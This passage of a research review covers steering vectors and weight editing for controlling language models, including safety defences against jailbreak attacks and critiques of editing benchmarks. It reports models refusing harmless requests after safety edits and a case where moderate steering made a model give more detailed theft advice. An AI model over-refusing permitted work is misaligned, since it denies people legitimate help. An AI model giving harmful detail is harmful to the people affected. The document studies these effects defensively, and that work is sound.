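They also fitted the curves on training questions and used them to predict preference on new ones. On the AxBench concepts, the predictions were fairly good for steering vectors, with R² between 0.65 and 0.80. For weight tuning and LoRA, seven of the eight R² values were below zero, the lowest being −12.03, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. A developer therefore can't count on a fitted curve to find a safe multiplier for new inputs, especially when changing the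 weights.

### SPLIT

Xu and colleagues used the analysis to design SPLIT, a training objective that works with all three kinds of intervention. Training minimizes

λ_p L_p + λ_n L_n + γ · max(0, θ − (L_n − L_p))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term is a penalty that applies until preference reaches a chosen margin θ. The coefficients λ_p, λ_n and γ weight the terms.

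Its main rival is RePS, another method that trains on preferred and rejected answers. On AxBench, an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Intervention | Gemma, RePS | Gemma, SPLIT | Qwen, RePS | Qwen, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights | 1.6362 | 1.6225 | 1.4163 | 1.4325 |
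| LoRA | 1.6525 | 1.6412 | 1.4013 | 1.6362 |
| Steering vector | 1.5550 | 1.6475 | 1.6412 | 1.6500 |

SPLIT always had the highest concept score, but RePS had the better overall balance on Gemma for local weights and LoRA. With only 80 test questions, most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The clearest gains are for LoRA on Qwen and vectors on Gemma. Training a vector at all matters more than the choice of training method. DiffMean, the untrained difference between average hidden states, scored just 1.0550 on Gemma.

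None of this tests resistance to attacks. Xu and colleagues say their work leaves "safety-critical content largely unexplored", so SPLIT is evidence about controlling behavior in general, but its value for safety is an open question.

### Specific instructions are harder

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same behavior at three levels of detail. Level 1 specifies what to express, such as autonomy. Level 2 specifies how to express it, such as by describing self-directed choices. Level 3 requires exact wording, such as the word "self-authored". The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and features of language. Its scores range from 0 to 4 and combine concept, instruction following and fluency.

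Averaging the paper's results for Gemma across the three subjects gives:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| PCA vector | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower averages, with RePS falling from 2.94 to 1.72 and DiffMean from 2.76 to 0.07.) At level 1, the better vectors work as well as a prompt. At level 3, the prompt still works as well as before, but RePS is much less effective and DiffMean does almost nothing. Qwen and Llama showed the same trend.

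In the STA paper, by contrast, vectors beat prompts, but the tasks differ. SafeEdit contains attacks meant to override a model's instructions, and the target behavior, refusal, is very broad. SteerEval has no such attacks. Together, the results suggest using vectors for broad dispositions under attack and prompts for detailed requirements. However, SteerEval tests neither STA nor safety, so no one has yet checked whether vectors could enforce a detailed safety policy, such as one that permits general chemistry but forbids particular recipes.

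### Steering only when there is a risk

*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), on which Xu is third author, introduces AutoSteer for models that take images as well as text. AutoSteer is designed to avoid side effects by leaving harmless inputs alone. It first finds the layer where the differences between safe and toxic inputs point most consistently in the same direction. A probe trained on 3,000 toxic and 3,000 safe examples then uses that layer to estimate the risk. AutoSteer shifts the model's word choices toward a standard refusal only if the estimate exceeds 0.5.

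On LLaVA-OV, AutoSteer cut the success rate of one set of text attacks from 60.0% to 4.2%, and of toxic images from 70.6% to zero. The model's scores on two tests of general ability didn't change. But steering every input lowered those scores by only 1.0 and 0.6 points, so there was little damage to avoid, at least of a kind that short-answer tests can detect. Steering every input also stopped more of the attacks that combined text and images, with 1.2% succeeding, compared with 9.6% under AutoSteer.

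AutoSteer can only be as good as its probe. It only reduced the success rate of image attacks from 52.0% to 43.7% on Chameleon, a model whose hidden states barely distinguish toxic images from safe ones. Steering every input reduced it to 29.3%. Outside researchers found a similar trade-off in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), where lowering the risk threshold stopped more attacks but reduced the model's general usefulness. Wu and colleagues didn't compare AutoSteer with a simpler system that uses the same probe and returns a fixed refusal, so it is hard to tell what the steering adds.

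They did find that strengthening a safety vector can make a particular answer more dangerous, even when it makes answers safer on average. When asked how to steal people's skis unnoticed, a model gave more detailed suggestions under moderate steering than under none. Stronger steering made it change the subject or refuse, but at some settings the answer became unsafe again.

A single fixed response is also a poor fit for many safety problems. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Steer* that the right behavior depends on the question. A model should refuse to help with a crime, but for some other questions it should refer the user to an expert. Their method produces a different steering vector for each input, and in their examples the model gave fewer harmful details than it did with a single average vector. Every steering method they tested, including their own,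 still produced some unsafe answers.

### Turning a steering vector into an edit

Another way to limit side effects is to use the vector only to decide which weights to change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, at the University of California, San Diego, argue that steering disturbs the whole hidden state when only a few parts of the model control the behavior. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up self-attention) and each feed-forward neuron, they compute a score g, the cosine similarity between the part's average output and the steering vector v. The score is positive if the part pushes toward the behavior and negative if it pushes against it. The edit then changes the part's output by

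λ(k · h)v̂, where λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1, and k picks out the inputs h for which the part already acts most strongly along that direction. The settings ρ and α control the size and number of the edits. Parts with weak scores get λ = 0 and stay unchanged. The result is an ordinary weight edit, so nobody has to add a vector at run time.

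Sun and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B with two kinds of attack. They report 17.2% better safety on average than the strongest steering baseline when methods are compared at equal performance on other tasks, although CAA came close on Mistral. They counted actual refusals, so broken text couldn't inflate the score as it can on SafeEdit. LLaMA-2's refusal rate fell to 0.05% when they spread the edits across all the parts.

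Even the selective edits did damage. The main version made Mistral refuse 73.15% of attacks, but it then solved only 13.10% of GSM8K problems. A variant with a hard cutoff for choosing parts refused 59.85% and solved 32.48%.

Most of the safety gain came from a few attention heads in late layers. Editing only feed-forward neurons helped much less and often damaged other abilities sooner. DINM edits a feed-forward matrix, which may partly explain why it does so much harm to a model's ordinary answers.

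## Can a model be repaired by one edit after another?

A developer who maintained a model by editing it would make a new edit whenever someone found an error, and each edit would have to keep working after later ones. ROME works well for single facts but fails quickly as edits accumulate. On LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured its reliability at 0.85 after one edit, 0.64 after ten, 0.23 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000. They designed WISE, the method behind ZJUNLP's third claim, to hold thousands of edits. It does far better than ROME on the usual tests, but outside researchers found that most of its success disappears when the model has to write its own answers.

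### Why successive edits interfere

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, explain the interference by splitting each edit into two vectors. For an input x, edit i adds this to the layer's output:

xΔWᵢ = (x · βᵢ)αᵢ

The activation vector βᵢ determines how strongly the input triggers the edit, and the influence vector αᵢ is the direction in which the edit pushes. Ideally, a question would trigger only its own edit, but it also weakly triggers many others. In the paper's example, three edits give three people's native languages as English, Russian and Dutch, but the edited model then gives the first person's language as Russian.

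For edit e, with its own input xₑ, they define the superimposed noise as the squared length of all the pushes combined, minus that of the right push alone:

noiseₑ = ‖Σᵢ (xₑ · βᵢ)αᵢ‖² − ‖(xₑ · βₑ)αₑ‖²

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right push has length 2 and that 100 other edits each add a stray push of length 0.2 at right angles to it. If the stray pushes all point the same way, they add up to a length of 20, and the noise (the length squared) is 400. If they are also at right angles to one another, the noise is only 4.

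In experiments on GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B, editing success fell as the noise grew, with a sharp drop past a certain level. Models edited with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, could no longer write coherent text when the noise was high. Cao and colleagues' remedy, DeltaEdit, keeps new influence vectors nearly at right angles to the old ones once interference passes a threshold. It improved editing performance by 16.8% over the best competing method. But a layer has a limited number of independent directions, and when old edits take up more than three quarters of them, DeltaEdit stops protecting the least important ones.

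### How WISE works

Wang and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle", in which existing methods could not achieve reliability, generalization and locality together over many edits. When a method changes the weights directly, the edits conflict with one another and with the model's existing knowledge. GRACE avoids these conflicts by storing each edit separately, but it rarely applies an edit when the question is reworded. The triangle is a pattern in test results, and nobody has proved it unavoidable.

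WISE copies W₂, the second weight matrix in one feed-forward network, and trains edits only into the copy, W₂′. The layer comes from the later-middle part of the model, such as layer 27. When a query reaches that layer, the first half of the network produces activations a, and WISE applies this rule:

output = aW₂′ if ‖a(W₂′ − W₂)‖₂ > ε

output = aW₂ otherwise

The quantity compared with ε measures how much the two matrices' outputs differ for the query. WISE sets ε to the smallest value that any edited question produced during editing, so a query goes through the copy only if the edits affect it more than they affected that question. Training includes a penalty that pushes the value up for edited questions and down for unrelated text.

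Packing every edit into the same weights would bring back the interference, so WISE divides the edits into groups. It trains a separate copy of W₂ on each group, changing only a random subset of the weights. It then merges the copies by discarding the smallest changes, choosing a positive or negative direction for each weight, and averaging the changes that agree with it. With two groups, the best results came from subsets of 20% of the weights, which overlap on about 4% of the weights. The merged version adds 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to its response time. A variant, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several copies and chooses among them for each query.

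### ZJUNLP's results

Wang and colleagues report these scores on ZsRE after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| FT-EWC (fine-tuning that protects important weights) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT, editing in batches | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

WISE has the best balance, and its perfect locality is impressive beside FT-EWC's 0.08. However, the unedited model already scored 0.36 on these questions, so WISE's reliability did not rise from zero. The routing also seems to lower reliability somewhat, since without the routing penalty reliability was 0.84 and locality 0.72.

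Performance declines as edits accumulate. After 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve averaged 0.73 across the three criteria, compared with 0.82 when the researchers specified which copy to use, so choosing the right copy is a large part of the problem. *MEMOIR* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that WISE's reliability on LLaMA-3 was 0.59 after 7,000 edits and 0.43 after 15,000, with locality still at 1.00.

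Wang and colleagues also made 600 edits to correct hallucinated text. They measured the perplexity of the corrected text, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. On LLaMA-2-7B, WISE lowered perplexity from 27.4 to 3.12, with locality at 0.99. GRACE lowered it to 9.34, while ROME raised it to 104.93. Low perplexity does not show that the model would write the correction itself, and the experiment did not test rewording.

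Wang and colleagues acknowledge three limitations: the choice among copies is imperfect, WISE-Retrieve's response time grows, and someone might edit a model to spread hate. They note that a user can discard the copy if its edits prove harmful. But discarding a merged copy removes all the edits in it, and GRACE is the only method for which the notes in EasyEdit's code repository describe a way to undo a single edit.

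### The usual tests overstate success

In their critique of model editing, Yang and colleagues used ZJUNLP's EasyEdit to test WISE and five other methods. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and scored each model only on questions it had originally got wrong. After a single edit to Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE's reliability on QAEdit was 0.998 under the usual test and 0.216 under a more realistic one. Its score on reworded questions fell from 0.877 to 0.122. Reliability also fell on ZsRE, from 0.999 to 0.139, so QAEdit's harder questions can't explain the drop. Across the six methods, single edits to this model succeeded on QAEdit only 38.5% of the time.

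Yang and colleagues identify four faults in the usual test:

- It asks exactly the question used for editing, with no instructions or other text around it.
- It uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct previous words of the answer, so one wrong word can't lead to another.
- It cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would add goes unseen.
- It gives credit for each matching token, even if the answer as a whole is wrong.

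Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Pablo". Under teacher forcing, the test replaces "Pablo" with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word. If the model then predicts "Coppola", it gets partial credit for an answer it would never have given on its own.

To see how much each fault matters, they changed the test one part at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8b. Each row of their results keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a version of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the new answer.

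| Test of reliability | FT-M | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add instructions before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Stop feeding in the correct words | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the output run to a natural stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

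WISE lost the most at the last step. Models edited with WISE gave the right answer almost half the time, but usually spoiled the answer by continuing to write. Yang and colleagues found that edited models tended to repeat the answer or add irrelevant or false statements. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The final score is therefore a harsh measure of whether WISE taught the model a fact, but a reasonable one of whether the model was usable afterward. Training the model to stop after the answer might recover some of the loss.

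After 1,000 successive edits on QAEdit, reliability under the realistic test averaged 9.3% across methods and models. Yang and colleagues describe this as the average without FT-M, but their results give 9.3% only if FT-M is included. FT-M alone averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged less than 3%. WISE scored 19.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 7.2% on Llama-3-8b and 6.0% on Mistral-7B.

WISE's locality on Llama-2-7b-chat was 0.676 under the usual test and 0.184 under the realistic one, well below the 1.00 that Wang and colleagues reported on ZsRE. WISE never changes the original weights, so an unrelated answer can change only if the router sends the query through the edited copy by mistake. The router seems to work much worse outside the conditions of the original experiments.

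A later test in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) supports this. After 743 successive ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, WISE's reliability was 0.379 with teacher forcing and 0.073 when the model generated text freely. The higher score is close to the 0.36 that LLaMA-2-7B had before any editing, so it may reflect little learning. Measurements of general abilities after a series of edits also show that, as with DINM, short-answer tests can miss serious damage. With WISE, a multiple-choice science score fell only from 0.802 to 0.778, but a reading comprehension score fell from 0.503 to 0.129 and an instruction-following score from 0.532 to 0.209.

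Both teams ran WISE through EasyEdit, so unsuitable default settings could have lowered both sets of results. *MEMOIR* reports a reliability of 0.59 for WISE after 7,000 ZsRE edits, well above Jung's teacher-forced score after about a tenth as many. This suggests that the set-up matters a lot, but settings can't explain why the same edited model scores so much lower when it writes its own answer.

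### Do newer methods hold up?

ZJUNLP accepted the criticism of its tests. On 4 March 2025, it added Yang and colleagues' evaluation method to EasyEdit with Yang's help, saying that the method "better aligns with real-world requirements". It kept teacher forcing as an option. It later added newer editing methods, including UltraEdit in June 2025. According to the repository notes, UltraEdit "scales stably to millions" of edits.

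*UltraEdit* (2025) reports a test with two million edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of this family of methods to a shared normalization step, which limits the size of updates and makes them increasingly independent of one another. Early edits can then make later ones easier, the reverse of what happens with ROME. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) presents a method that outperformed UltraEdit on most measures over about 20,000 edits, made one at a time, on each of two datasets.

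A stable model may still answer badly when it writes freely. AlphaEdit limits each change to directions meant to preserve existing knowledge. In Jung and colleagues' ZsRE test, its reliability was 0.882 with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens, and 0.538 without it. A claim of millions of successful edits also needs to be tested without teacher forcing.

Jung and colleagues' own method, GLIME, did better in free generation, scoring 0.670 for reliability and 0.598 on reworded questions. With each edit, it retrains on a few earlier edits and also trains on examples of good and bad general answers. The instruction-following score fell only from 0.532 to 0.486. GLIME was a large improvement on WISE, but a third of the edits still failed after fewer than 1,000 had been made.

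The best remedy may be to stop making edits one at a time. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning got its poor reputation because researchers trained a model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next. They trained LLaMA-3-8B this way on 1,000 ZsRE facts, divided into five groups. By the end, success was 96% on the last group but 51% on the first. When they went through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training, every group reached at least 97%.

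Their method, LocFT-BF, combines this ordinary procedure with training in small batches and a careful choice of which weights to change. They report that it handled 100,000 edits without harming the model's general abilities. When a new error appears, a developer adds the correction to the list and fine-tunes on the whole list again, either right away or after collecting a few more corrections. This may be a practical way to maintain a model, but it means each repair is no longer a separate patch. It also weakens the case for special editing methods, since LocFT-BF is mostly standard training.

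### What else should an edit change?

Even an edit that passes every test so far can leave a model inconsistent. Correcting where a person went to university, for example, may require changing the model's beliefs about that person's occupation. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that researchers have not worked out what a correct edit should do in such cases. If a model is edited to treat Obama and Trudeau as compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit alone doesn't supply the evidence needed to choose.

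Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences stating 100,000 facts. The facts followed set rules, so that a person's education, for example, made certain occupations more likely. A separate statistical model used Bayes' theorem to calculate how beliefs should change after each edit. They then edited the language model by fine-tuning it with LoRA.

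The edits always succeeded, but when a related fact should also have changed, the language model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. In one example, an edit to a woman's university should have made "politician" her most likely occupation, but the model did not make the inference. It also assigned inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation, both before and after editing.

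A larger model might do better, and Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method. Still, Jung and colleagues found a similar weakness in models with seven or eight billion parameters. On questions that required several steps of reasoning from edited facts, GLIME had the best accuracy on LLaMA-3.1, at 18.4%, and WISE had 2.8%.

Hase and colleagues raise the further problem that most editing benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, which earlier research found easier than correcting mistakes. QAEdit avoids this by using questions the models had got wrong.

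### Supplying facts in the prompt

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, argue for leaving the weights alone and giving the model selected facts to reason from in its context, the text it reads before answering. Edits then don't accumulate in the weights, and a developer can correct or remove one entry in a list of facts without disturbing the others. Selecting the facts matters because IKE, which also works through the prompt, changed many unrelated answers.

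Yang and colleagues acknowledge that methods that supply facts in context may outperform weight editing on question answering, although they didn't test any. These methods therefore seem a better default for a company that runs its own model and wants to keep its answers up to date. But like steering vectors, they do little for a model whose weights are public.

### Repeated safety edits

A safety team would want to make a new edit whenever someone found a new jailbreak, but most of the evidence on repeated editing concerns facts. WISE's tests covered facts and hallucinations, and the DINM paper left successive edits to future work.

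Cao and colleagues' analysis suggests that safety edits could interfere with one another more than factual ones. A safety edit has to apply to many different requests, while an edit about one person's native language should apply to very few questions. One harmful request could therefore trigger dozens of earlier safety edits. Since most of them would push the model toward refusal, they might reinforce one another and stop harmful answers, but they might also make the model refuse harmless requests, a problem DINM can already cause with a single edit.

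Keeping the edits in a separate copy, as WISE does, could limit the damage. ToxEdit already uses a similar arrangement for safety. But the router would have to detect harmful requests that attackers have disguised, which is harder than detecting a reworded factual question.
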